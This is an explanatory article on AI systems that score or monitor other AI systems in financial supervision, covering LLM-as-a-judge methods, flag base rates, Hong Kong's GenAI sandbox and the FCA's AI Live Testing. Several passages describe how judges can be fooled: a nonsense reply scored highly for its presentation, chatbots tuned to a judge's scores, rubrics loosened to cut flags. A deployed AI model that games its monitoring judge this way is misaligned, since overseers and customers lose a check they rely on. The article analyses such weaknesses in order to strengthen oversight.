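# AI systems that judge other AI systems in financial supervision

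## What it means for one AI system to judge another in a market

Financial supervisors check that banks, brokers, fund managers and exchanges follow the rules. Most supervisors are public authorities, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in the UK or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the US. Some are self-regulatory bodies, such as FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Firms now use AI to trade, lend, advise and answer customers, and supervisors have started to build or try out AI systems to monitor those firms. In some of these projects, one AI system (the AI judge) assesses the output, behaviour or inner workings of another (the judged system).

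A supervisor authorises firms to do business and examines them by reading records, questioning staff and testing controls. It also watches markets for manipulation and for risks that build up across many firms, and it enforces the rules with fines, bans or court cases. AI could help with most of this. The SEC created an AI task force in August 2025, and Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI* lists the uses the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, has in mind for AI: assessing risk before examinations, detecting possible fraud, reviewing company disclosures faster and evaluating risks to the whole market.

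The case for AI checks rests mostly on volume. In a traditional examination, a small team requests a sample of files and reads them. That works fairly well when human advisers write the letters. A chatbot can send thousands of answers in a day, and one change to its instructions can alter all of them long before the next examination. The supervisor's workload is also growing. The FCA already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, and about 60,000 more businesses will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's data on wholesale markets run to a billion rows a day.

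The second part of the argument is about speed. In *Regulating with AI While Regulating AI*, a post on a United Arab Emirates government site, the financial analyst Alnaqbi (2026) argues that periodic supervision struggles to keep pace with markets that move this fast. Tuhin Kanta Pandey, chairman of India's securities regulator, SEBI, drew a similar conclusion in a speech covered in The Hans India's *From institutions to algorithms*, saying that regulation must move "from supervising institutions to supervising systems and technology".

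Neither man offers a measurement, and firms' use of AI is more uneven than the speeches suggest. Some EU firms use AI in portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by ESMA, the EU's securities authority, found that uptake varies. Some of the pressure on supervisors comes from what they expect firms to do next.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

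The idea comes from machine-learning research, where it is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of the field by Yu (2025), credits the approach to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. Human raters were slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures, which count how many words a text shares with a reference answer, often didn't match human ratings on open-ended tasks. So researchers gave a strong language model some criteria and had it do the rating.

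Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a bond fund is "as safe as a savings account". The judge first receives the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and perhaps the fund's factsheet. This input limits what the judge can find. Without the factsheet, it can assess the tone of the answer but has little basis for checking the facts about this particular fund.

The judge must score each answer using a rubric, which is a written set of criteria and a scale. A rubric might rate balance from 1 to 5, with a 1 for any answer that presents a product as safe when it can lose money. The judge then gives a score, sometimes with reasons. Any answer that scores at or below a threshold chosen by the firm, say 2, goes to a person in the compliance department, who reads the exchange and decides what to do.

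The rubric deserves the most suspicion. Many financial rules are principle-based, meaning that they set an outcome, such as communications that are "fair, clear and not misleading", but no precise test. Someone has to turn that phrase into criteria before a machine can score against it. If the criteria are a poor interpretation of the rule, a judge that applies them consistently will repeat the same legal error.

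Yu describes three ways an AI judge can work. It can score one output at a time, compare two outputs and pick the better one, or work through a checklist of narrower questions. Comparison is popular for ranking chatbots but is of limited use for compliance, because the better of two answers may still break the rule. A checklist is closer to how a compliance officer works, and it records which criteria the output failed.

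A supervisor also has to decide how far to trust the score. Yu reports correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between the verdicts of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the pooled preferences of human raters on well-known chatbot benchmarks. These correlations are impressive, but they measure aggregate agreement about which answers people like, and a supervisor needs to know whether a particular answer broke a rule. Yu also cites work in which a GPT-4 judge ranked a nonsense reply highly because of how it was presented. This should concern anyone using an AI judge where there is a commercial incentive for the judged system to pass.

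A newer variant suits AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps with tools and limited human direction. The judge is itself an agent and examines the full sequence of actions as well as the result. Yu reports that in the study that introduced the method, which used 55 software-development tasks, the agent judge disagreed with the majority view of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a language model that saw only the final output. Those were coding tasks with itemised requirements, so the figures do not carry over to investment advice. Examining the actions still matters in finance, because a trading agent can end the day with an unremarkable position after placing and cancelling many orders that it never meant to fill, and a judge that sees only the position would miss this.

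### What regulators call it

No securities authority is known to describe its own tools as "AI as a judge", though one may exist. Regulators mostly use other terms, of which Hong Kong's "AI vs AI" is the closest. The FCA has announced plans to become an "agentic regulator", and it calls one planned tool a market first responder agent. Pandey uses the terms SupTech and RegTech, short for supervisory and regulatory technology. The chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, has spoken of building AI to police markets, in the wording of Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

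A good deal of what regulators announce as AI supervision is AI reading the work of humans rather than judging other AI systems, which causes some confusion. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communication. A tool that searches traders' messages for signs of collusion may be very useful, but if people wrote the messages, the tool is not judging another AI system. The same applies to the FCA's plan to have generative AI review documents that firms submit.

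### Three arrangements

Where there is an AI system at both ends, the cases differ in who runs the judge and what it looks at.

In the simplest arrangement, a firm's AI judge checks the firm's own AI. The bank in the example above buys or builds a judge, writes the rubric, sets the threshold and reviews the outputs that the judge flags. A supervisor may encourage this and ask to see the results, but the verdict is still the firm's. The verdict can show that an output met the bank's own criteria, but the supervisor still has to find out for itself whether those criteria were any good.

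A supervisor, or someone acting for it, can also use its own tool to test a firm's credit model or chatbot directly, by feeding it cases or estimating which inputs drove its decisions. This requires access, which may be difficult because the firm itself will often be unable to inspect the inner workings of the model behind its product. In ESMA's survey, 81% of firms' generative AI use cases rely on commercial models. Almost half add retrieval, which supplies the model with documents relevant to the question, and 15% involve fine-tuning, or further training on chosen data.

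Securities regulators are most familiar with surveillance, in which a supervisor's system searches the orders, trades and positions produced by firms' algorithms for patterns that suggest abuse. Chakraborty and Bhatia, in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*, describe analysts in Mumbai using AI to sift trading volumes, derivative positions and the identifiers attached to trading algorithms. They report, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that SEBI took action against a unit of JPMorgan Chase six days after its systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction. An AI-generated alert was one of several factors behind the case. SEBI has since lifted the trading ban, after impounding the alleged gains, and its investigation continues.

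An alert of that kind identifies conduct that looks like manipulation, and it would be the same whether a person or a program had chosen the orders. Finding out why a program chose them, and whether it would do so again, requires examining the program. So of the three arrangements, only a supervisor's tool that examines a firm's model judges the model itself on the authority's behalf.

A legal study by Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares five existing regimes, among them Swiss anti-money-laundering supervision and self-regulation in India's securities markets. It distinguishes direct, delegated and hybrid oversight, categories that concern which institution should supervise. A bank's internal AI judge starts out as a control inside the firm and fits none of them. It begins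 to resemble delegated supervision if the authority comes to rely on the judge's verdicts instead of its own checks, which could happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it.

### Where the person stands

Every arrangement also needs an answer to the question of what the machine may do by itself. The most convenient scale has four levels and comes from a non-binding toolkit that IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, issued on 25 May 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) records. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq gives the definitions:

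- **Human in control:** the AI system cannot act alone, and a person uses or ignores its output at their discretion.
- **Human in the loop:** the system acts on its output only if a person approves.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts unless a person disapproves.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts without human involvement.

Suppose an AI judge can withhold a chatbot's answer. With a human in control, the judge reports a low score and a compliance officer decides what, if anything, to do. With a human in the loop, the judge prepares to withhold the answer and waits for the officer's approval. With a human on the loop, the judge withholds the answer unless the officer releases it. With the human out of the loop, the judge withholds the answer and the officer may never hear of it. Moving from "in" to "on" the loop changes what happens when the officer is busy or asleep, from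 sending the answer to withholding it.

The scale applies separately to the judge and to the judged system. A trading algorithm may run with no human involvement while the system that watches it can only alert a person. Saying that a market has "a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear whether the human is involved in the trading or in the monitoring.

Regulators use the phrase "human-in-the-loop" loosely. ETV Bharat's *Balancing Tech And Trust* (2026) reports that SEBI plans guidelines that would require firms to take a "human-in-the-loop" approach, so that critical decisions stay subject to human supervision. Under IOSCO's definitions, this supervision could mean that a person approves each decision or only that a person has the power to object. The position is firmer for the authorities' own enforcement work. Atkins has said that algorithmic detection cannot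 be the sole basis of an SEC enforcement action, and Alnaqbi would treat automated outputs as inputs to a regulator's judgment.

Putting a person in the right place does not guarantee effective oversight. The bulletin on Mondaq relays IOSCO's warning about automation bias, the tendency of human overseers to rely too much on a machine's output. How much they should rely on a flag depends on a calculation that is easy to get wrong.

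### What a flag is worth

Two numbers describe how well a judge works. The catch rate is the share of faulty cases that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. In an invented example, a chatbot produces 10,000 answers, of which 2% are faulty, and a fairly good judge checks them with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
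|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 180 of the 200 faulty answers. It also flags 5% of the sound ones, which comes to 490 because there are so many of them. Only 180 of its 670 flags are right, or about 27%, so a compliance officer who treats each flag as a finding will usually be wrong.

The judge is still very useful for deciding which answers to read first, though it is a poor way to decide who has broken a rule. If checking an answer takes six minutes, reading all 10,000 would take 1,000 hours, while reading only the flagged ones would take 67.

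Improving the catch rate barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the judge caught every faulty answer, with the same false alarm rate, 29% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with the catch rate back at 90%, would raise that share to about 65%. The rarity of faulty answers matters as much. If only 0.2% of answers were faulty, about 3.5% of the original judge's flags would be correct, and serious market abuse may well be rarer than that. Overall accuracy is no guide either, because this judge gives the correct verdict on 94.9% of answers, while a judge that never flagged anything would score 98%.

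A stricter threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms, so somebody has to choose between them. The Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in retail financial services, recommended an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model" to the FCA. According to National Law Review, the report said the FCA would have to calibrate its tolerances and materiality thresholds so that closer monitoring does not discourage innovation and competition. If a person reviews the flagged answers, staff spend time checking the 490 sound ones, but without that review, 490 customers get no reply.

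The 20 missed answers are harder to deal with, because nothing draws attention to them. Their number is known only because the example is invented. A real firm would have to look for them among the 9,330 answers that its judge passed. If it checked a random sample of 500, it would find about one on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none and concluding that its judge misses nothing.

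## Hong Kong: banks use AI to check AI in a regulator's sandbox

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, launched a sandbox for generative AI in August 2024. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which firms try out new technology while the regulator observes. In some of the first trials, banks had one language model score the output of another, and the HKMA has since made "AI vs AI" a theme of the programme. The banks run the judges, so each bank is using AI to check its own AI. The HKMA chooses the projects, arranges the computing power and comments on the work.

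### How the sandbox works

A bank applies by sending the HKMA an outline of its system and planned models, a preliminary risk assessment, a timeline and details of any technology partner. Under the *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2025), the HKMA considers how innovative and complex each proposal is, what it could contribute to the industry and whether it makes fair use of the computing power. Every project should include some AI safety component, such as bias detection or output monitoring. Projects that test a wide range of risk controls take priority over simpler ones, so the trials are probably more careful than the average bank's use of AI.

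The trials run at a supercomputing centre operated by Cyberport, the HKMA's partner in the scheme. Banks also get technical support and early feedback from supervisors. The Insurance Authority's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox++* (2026) gives the most detailed terms, which apply to the sandbox's 2026 extension to other financial firms. Under these terms, firms pay only their own costs, and participation generally lasts six to eight months, including preparation. Firms may use public, anonymised or synthetic data. They update their regulator when asked and submit a final report on outcomes and lessons.

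Supervisors therefore see a design, a risk assessment, some progress updates and the firm's own account of what happened. The terms do not require a firm to hand over its AI judge's rubric or individual verdicts, and they do not provide for the regulator to rerun the tests. Supervisors could presumably ask for more than the terms require.

Admission to the sandbox does not mean that the HKMA endorses a product, and a bank must still follow its normal procedures for adopting new technology before using the product after the trial. The HKMA's terms also offer no formal recognition, although etnet's *【ＡＩ】興業銀行香港分行完成香港金管局第二期生成式人工智能沙盒測試* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong branch of Industrial Bank gained it by completing a trial of a tool for investigating suspicious transactions. The safer reading is that the branch completed a trial.

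### What the first cohort tested

The first cohort ran from early 2025 to 31 October 2025, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (Chu, 2025), a letter to banks from the HKMA's head of banking supervision. The HKMA picked 15 use cases, involving 10 banks and four technology partners, from more than 40 submissions. The selected cases included loan assessments, customer chatbots and tools for fraud investigators. The HKMA published the findings on the closing day in *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, and says lessons from the cohort also guided Project Noor, a separate prototype for supervisors.

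Much of the evaluation used older methods. One bank trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 sample narratives to draft reports of suspicious transactions. It compared the drafts with its experts' reports, using two measures of shared wording that run from 0 to 1. Both scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86. The model had learned to write like the bank's staff, but a draft that named the wrong account would still score almost as high.

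Another bank used a language model as the judge. It wanted a small, cheap model that could read financial news and identify investment opportunities. A large model first annotated news articles with step-by-step reasoning that linked each one to investment decisions and industries. The bank trained three successive versions of the small model, changing the data or the training method each time. The judge then compared each version with the next on 500 test articles, assessing the logic of the investment case and the coverage of affected industries. It preferred the third version on logic in over 70% of cases and on coverage in 69%.

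With 500 articles, chance could move a figure like 69% by about four percentage points either way, so chance alone does not explain the judge's preference. It is much less clear that the judge was right. The bank also calculated a "hit rate", but it used a large model's analysis as the reference and did not count successful predictions. Large models had supplied the training examples, the verdicts and the reference answers, so a mistake they shared could have gone unnoticed. The HKMA reports no comparison with human analysts' opinions or with what later happened to the industries in the news.

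One bank used a better design to test its chatbot for bias. It wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute of the customer, such as age or gender, and put them to the chatbot along with some neutral questions. It then replaced demographic words in the answers with placeholders. Software measured how similar the answers were, while a language model rated their clarity and classified their tone. The bank assessed more than 500 results this way.

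The placeholders made it harder for the judge to tell which kind of customer an answer was for, which limited the effect of any bias the judge had. Comparing answers in pairs also helps, because a judge that scores one answer too high will probably score the other too high as well, so the difference between them is still informative. The method cannot detect a chatbot that gives everyone the same bad advice. The HKMA describes the procedure but gives no scores from it.

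### A rubric with a flaw in it

The HKMA also provides a sample prompt for an AI judge to rate a chatbot's answer on fairness, stereotyping and inclusivity, from 1 ("strongly fails") to 5 ("strongly meets"), and give brief reasons.

The HKMA advises banks to make every criterion unambiguous, but the one for stereotyping is ambiguous. It is a yes-or-no question about whether a response reinforces harmful stereotypes. A judge could give a 5 to a response with no stereotypes, because it meets the standard, or to one full of them, because the answer to the question is yes. A capable model will usually guess what the author meant, but a bank that looked only at the scores wouldn't notice when the model guessed wrong.

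The next step in the HKMA's instructions is to average the scores for each criterion and analyse specific failures. Analysing the failures matters more, because a high average can hide them. If 490 answers score 5 and 10 score 1, the average is 4.92, even though ten answers may have broken a rule.

People did plenty of checking in the first cohort. Subject experts reviewed machine-written variants of customer questions before one chatbot trained on them. At another bank, compliance staff decided the cases that an identity-matching model had marked as uncertain, and the bank used their decisions to improve the model. In these examples, people reviewed training data or the output of a bank's main system, not the scores of an AI judge. Checking a judge requires having people score the same answers and counting how often they agree with it. The HKMA's report contains no such count, and no catch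 rate or false alarm rate for any language model used as a judge. The HKMA nevertheless credits the method with "rapid, consistent and continuous evaluation".

### What the approval figures measure

According to the report, users rated 86% of the AI outputs favourably and over 70% of the AI-generated credit assessments as valuable references. The HKMA does not give the number of outputs or raters, or the rating scale.

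Marketing-Interactive reported the first figure as 86% of users rating the system positively, rather than 86% of outputs being rated positively. The two shares can differ because an enthusiastic tester who rates 100 outputs counts 100 times in a share of outputs but only once in a share of users.

Neither version would measure accuracy. In the HKMA's illustration of a loan assessment, the model writes that the applicant's debt coverage ratio is 1.4, above the bank's minimum of 1.2. A loan officer may value a draft like this because it presents the case in the right order, even if she has to correct the ratio. She may also approve a draft that leaves out a lawsuit she has never heard of. To measure accuracy, someone would have to check the numbers against the borrower's records and look for omissions.

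Preparation time for suspicious transaction reports and case narratives fell by 30% to 80%, and one kind of memo took about five minutes instead of a day. These savings are useful, but they also increase the number of documents that someone has to check.

### The second cohort and its deepfakes

The HKMA announced the second cohort on 15 October 2025. The cohort comprised 27 use cases, chosen from over 60 proposals, and involved 20 banks and 14 technology partners. The HKMA called "AI vs AI" a defining theme and gave automated quality checks on AI-generated outputs as an example. Several participants would also use AI in simulated attacks to test their defences against deepfakes and other digital fraud. Trials began in early 2026, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation*.

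"AI vs AI" therefore covers two different exercises. In a quality check, an AI judge assesses the bank's own chatbot or report writer, and nobody knows beforehand which outputs are faulty. In a simulated attack, the bank tests its detector on fakes made for the purpose. Because the bank knows the right answer in every case, it can count the misses, which makes the deepfake trials easier to score. However, the detector looks for a fraudster's AI rather than checking the bank's own.

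According to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, HSBC reported that none of about 20 deepfake attempts got past its controls. This is encouraging, but a system that misses one deepfake in ten would still stop all 20 about 12% of the time. Ping An Digital Bank reported more than 96% detection accuracy. If half the attempts in a test were fake, 96% accuracy could mean that the system missed 8% of the fakes and accepted every genuine customer, or that it caught every fake and rejected 8% of the genuine customers. Biometric Update also says the limited public detail on methods makes it hard to compare the systems or predict how they would perform against real attacks.

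The HKMA marked the end of the second cohort on 15 October 2026. The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* lists the headline results:

| System | Reported result | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-analysis agent | Query times down 95%, with full accuracy | How many queries, and how hard they were |
| Fraud system for opening accounts | Onboarding about 40% shorter | How much fraud it missed |
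| Wealth-management chatbots | Above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance | Who or what gave the scores |

The last row is the most relevant to AI judges. The Standard doesn't say whether people or a language model marked the chatbots' answers. If people checked them against the product documents, 99 out of 100 is a strong result, but if a language model did the marking, the figure depends on how well that model spotted errors. The HKMA also released a report on the cohort that day, with good practices for "AI vs AI", according to HK01's *金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢*.

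More than 60% of the second cohort's use cases involved AI agents, and the HKMA has changed its rules to account for them. New guidance replaces its 2019 principles on AI and sets out in more detail what it expects of boards and risk managers. The HKMA also plans a discussion paper on a possible register of important AI agents and ways to intervene when one goes wrong.

### Securities firms join, and one bank tries an AI reviewer

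In March 2026, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) and the regulators for insurance (IA) and pensions (MPFA) joined the HKMA in widening the scheme through their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026). The scheme, now called GenA.I. Sandbox++, admits brokers, fund managers, insurers and pension trustees as well as banks. Suggested projects include checking whether firms sell investment products only to suitable customers, and finding deficiencies in the documents of companies that want to list their shares. The scheme's terms encourage all participants to use AI to validate AI outputs.

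The regulators announced the first Sandbox++ cohort on 27 August 2026. It has 36 use cases, chosen from nearly 100 proposals, and involves 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. BOCI Securities, Dah Sing Securities and China Asset Management (Hong Kong) are on MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026). The cohort focuses on agents, and HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* describes pilots in which AI oversees the actions of other AI applications. Technical trials were due to start later in 2026. Final reports usually follow six to eight months after selection, which would be between late February and late April 2027, so it is too early for results on securities firms.

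Hang Seng Bank plans to test such a check, according to *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, a report in the Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞. A generative chatbot drafts a reply to a customer's question, and a second system, which the bank calls an "AI reviewer", examines the draft before the customer sees it. The aim is to make replies more accurate, better in tone and more compliant with the rules. The bank will run the trial on public or synthetic data in a monitored environment.

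The description omits the most important step, which is what happens to a draft that fails. The chatbot could rewrite it, a member of staff could take over, or the customer could get an apology and a number to call. If the chatbot rewrites drafts until the reviewer accepts one, the final reply could still contain errors that the reviewer tends to miss. The bank has not said which model does the reviewing, who wrote its criteria or how strict the threshold is. Hang Seng does say that people will make the final decision in a second project, which helps to check companies that want to open accounts.

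Hang Seng's project in the first cohort, which used AI to extract information for fraud investigations, was easier to evaluate because software can check an extracted date or amount against a known answer. In synthetic test cases, over 90% of the extracted data matched the reference data. The bank wants a judge for chatbot replies because they have no single correct wording, which also makes the judge harder to evaluate.

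### When the bank chooses its own judge

The HKMA argues that automated checks improve accuracy and consistency "at a scalable level". The need for scale is plausible, since a 2026 survey covered in HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* found that 90% of Hong Kong financial institutions use or plan to use generative AI, up from 75% a year earlier, and that 13% already use AI agents. The first cohort also provides some evidence of wider coverage, as a fine-tuned language model analysed every case narrative, while traditional sampling had covered only a fraction.

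The cost of checking a judge does not have to grow with the number of answers it reads. People can check a judge about as well by marking several hundred answers whether it reads ten thousand or a million. But they have to repeat the marking whenever the bank significantly changes the chatbot, the judge or the rubric.

Independence is a harder problem because the bank picks the chatbot, the judge, the rubric and the threshold. The sandbox lets firms work with any technology provider, and its terms don't stop a bank from buying the chatbot and the judge from the same one. Some suppliers already serve several banks. Ant Digital Technologies (2025), for example, announced that it would support multiple institutions in the second cohort, including Fubon Bank with a mobile banking assistant.

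This matters even if no bank cheats. The HKMA warns in its report that small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's output, and a rubric is part of a prompt. A project team with a deadline might try five wordings and keep the one that raises the fewest flags. Each change may seem reasonable, since many flags are false alarms, but the judge ends up more lenient than anyone intended. The HKMA also suggests using the judge's scores to refine the model. That is sensible during development, but a chatbot tuned to a particular judge's scores will get inflated scores from that judge.

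Banks already deal with a similar problem in training. According to the HKMA, participants typically set aside about 10% of their data and used it only for the final evaluation. They could test the judge in the same way, using a set of human-marked answers that the project team never sees.

The main reply to the objection is that people outside the project team can check the judge. Banks organise risk control in three lines of defence: the business units that take the risks, the risk and compliance departments that oversee them, and internal audit, which checks both. Compliance can write the rubric and set the threshold, audit can test the judge, and staff can read a sample of the answers. The bank also has a reason to want a strict judge, because Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, has said that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused a problem with a bank's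 controls (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). That threat is real but distant, and a strict judge raises false alarms that take up staff time every day.

The reply is good as long as the second and third lines reach their own view. When the HKMA launched the second cohort, its deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, encouraged banks to use AI in those lines too, according to HKMA (2025). Compliance staff with their own tools could examine far more than they do now. But if the second and third lines adopt the project team's judge and rubric, all three lines of defence will rely on the same judgement.

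A random sample of answers may contain almost no faulty ones, so the banks could plant some, as was done in the deepfake trials. If internal audit mixed in 200 answers it knew to be wrong and the judge flagged 180 of them, the bank could estimate that the judge catches 90% of the kinds of error that audit included, give or take about four points. Supervisors could instead supply the planted answers without telling the bank which ones they are, but the sandbox's published terms don't provide for this.

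## The United Kingdom: testing firms' AI with the regulator present

The UK's FCA runs AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems in live markets with help from the regulator and an outside testing company. Hong Kong's sandbox, by contrast, lets firms test on public, anonymised or synthetic data. Real customers may do things that the designers of synthetic customers didn't think of, such as pasting in half a pension statement and asking whether they can retire. Live testing should therefore turn up problems that a sandbox misses, but the FCA has not yet published its evaluation of the scheme.

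### Who gets in

The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025 and received 67 responses from firms, civil society, academics, large technology companies and testing specialists (FCA, *FS25/5*, 2025). It opened applications in July, two months before it published *FS25/5*, its reply to those responses. It planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each (FCA, 2025).

Applicants need a mature proof of concept that they intend to launch soon. Firms that are still experimenting can use a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) presents live testing as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which firms build proofs of concept that never reach the market. So the FCA is trying to help firms launch AI products as well as to check that the products are safe. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when the sensible advice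 is not to launch.

Professional Paraplanner's *FCA helps firms to test AI* (2025) named the first seven firms on 4 December 2025. The FCA (2026) later announced eight more places.

| Cohort | Start | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| First | October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl |
| Second | April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |

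Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, appears twice, so there are 14 firms in all. The second cohort's projects include credit-score insights for consumers, payments made by AI agents, money-laundering detection and identity checks. Some firms are testing "targeted support" for investments, or suggestions designed for groups of similar customers instead of individual advice. The technology ranges from small language models to neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules.

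### What Advai does

The testing company is Advai, a London business that specialises in automated testing of AI. It works with the FCA's staff to help each firm decide how to evaluate its system, monitor it once it is live and manage the risks. Because the FCA chose Advai, firms have a tester they did not pick, which Hong Kong's banks lack. However, Advai (2025) said in its press release that it would shape best practices for AI deployment, and because it sells AI testing, it benefits if best practice includes a lot of it.

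The FCA has described what the tests measure only in general terms. An earlier version of its *FS25/5* page (FCA, 2025) mentions "output-driven validation", which presumably means assessing a system by what it produces rather than how it works inside. *Live Updates*, an unofficial digest of regulatory news, lists the parts of a system that firms should document: the model, its context and risks, governance, human oversight, evaluation and controls.

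Suppose a lender has a tool that tells customers why their credit score fell. Before launch, a tester could feed it 500 invented customer files, each with a known reason for the fall, and count how often the tool gives the right reason. After launch, nobody has the right answers in advance, so the lender would have to have staff check a sample of real explanations against the customers' files, and watch for complaints or for customers who ask the same question again. It could also compare error rates between groups of customers if it checked enough explanations for each group.

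Testing outputs works even on a model that the firm bought and cannot inspect, but a tester learns only about the cases it tries. If none of the 500 invented customers has recently divorced, the test shows very little about how the tool explains closing a joint account.

It is also unclear whether AI Live Testing involves an AI judge. Automated testing can mean a language model that scores answers or a program that compares a figure with the correct one. The FCA's announcement of the second cohort doesn't specify which kind Advai uses, or what result a firm needs before it launches. Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA has promised an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. The most useful figure in the report would be the number of systems that firms changed or abandoned because of the tests. If all 15 places led to a launch with no changes, either the FCA selected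 unusually good systems or the tests found little.

### Whether a firm gets legal protection

Completing the tests probably does not protect a firm from enforcement. When the FCA announced the second cohort, it offered firms tailored support but did not waive its rules or promise to refrain from enforcement. It also repeated that it would rely on its existing regulations rather than add new ones for AI. Completing the tests therefore does not earn a firm a special AI licence, and a chatbot that misleads customers breaks the same rules whether or not Advai has tested it.

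The FCA's later statements, as two law firms summarise them, are consistent with this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that firms remain responsible for the AI they build, buy and use, including its outputs. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's message as being that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models, so presumably they cannot outsource it to a test either.

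The records of a test may still matter in a dispute. They are good evidence that a bank took care if they show it found a weakness and fixed it, but good evidence against the bank if it launched anyway. A firm may also have some informal protection, since the FCA could find it awkward to punish a design that FCA staff had discussed at length. But that would be at the FCA's discretion, and a firm would be unwise to count on it.

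### What the FCA has seen firms do

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), a set of examples from its dealings with industry, its supervisory work and its testing programmes, including AI Live Testing. It accompanied a speech by the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the FCA do more to explain what it expects, and in March 2026 the FCA committed to sharing examples.

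The document contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It covers AI that a firm builds, AI that it buys and AI that staff use to support their decisions. A firm's AI judge would normally fall into the last group. If a judge decides which chatbot answers a compliance officer reads, the FCA's observations apply equally to the judge and the chatbot.

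Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA warned against relying too heavily on language models to spot signs of vulnerability without proper testing and safeguards. The FCA considers customers vulnerable when their circumstances make them more likely to suffer harm, such as when they have recently lost a partner. The warning is especially relevant to AI judges because their task is very similar. In both cases, a model reads a conversation and decides whether to raise a flag.

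The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes, as good practice, a firm that keeps a live list of vulnerability signals, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser. The list is easy to inspect and update, but customers do not always use the expected words. A widow may write only that her husband always dealt with the pension. A good language model might well recognise that he has died, but the firm won't know how reliably it does so until it tests the model on a few hundred such messages.

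The FCA also criticised some firms for assuming that customers would understand their AI's output. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes a firm that, by contrast, used AI to improve its replies to complaints and then tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before deployment. The consumers found it clearer. An AI judge could have scored the same replies for clarity in minutes, but only by predicting what the consumers would think.

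### When a good answer does not help

In 2025 research by the FCA, language models seemed able to simplify financial concepts, but testing their output still required both human and automated evaluation, according to Mortgage Solutions' *FCA research finds there are important opportunities with AI* (2025). The FCA published the work to prompt debate, not as guidance.

In one experiment that simulated choosing a savings account, adding a chatbot to a page of questions and answers did not help participants choose the right one.

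An AI judge that read those conversations could easily have missed this. It would have checked whether each reply was accurate, polite and clear, and it might have given every reply full marks. The failure appears only when someone checks which account the person chose, and that choice is not in the text the judge reads. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so a current one might do better in the same experiment, but the evaluation problem remains.

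This is a strong reason to combine the two kinds of evaluation. Software can check thousands of replies for a missing fee or a wrong interest rate, a task that would bore human readers and lead them to make mistakes. Tests with people can show whether anyone understood the reply and made a better decision because of it. A firm that can afford only a small human study should probably use it to test decisions and leave checking fees and rates to the software.

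### How much a human reviewer can catch

The FCA regards human review as important but does not want firms to rely on it too heavily. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that a firm that depends on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model, or how the model is used, so that the problems do not arise.

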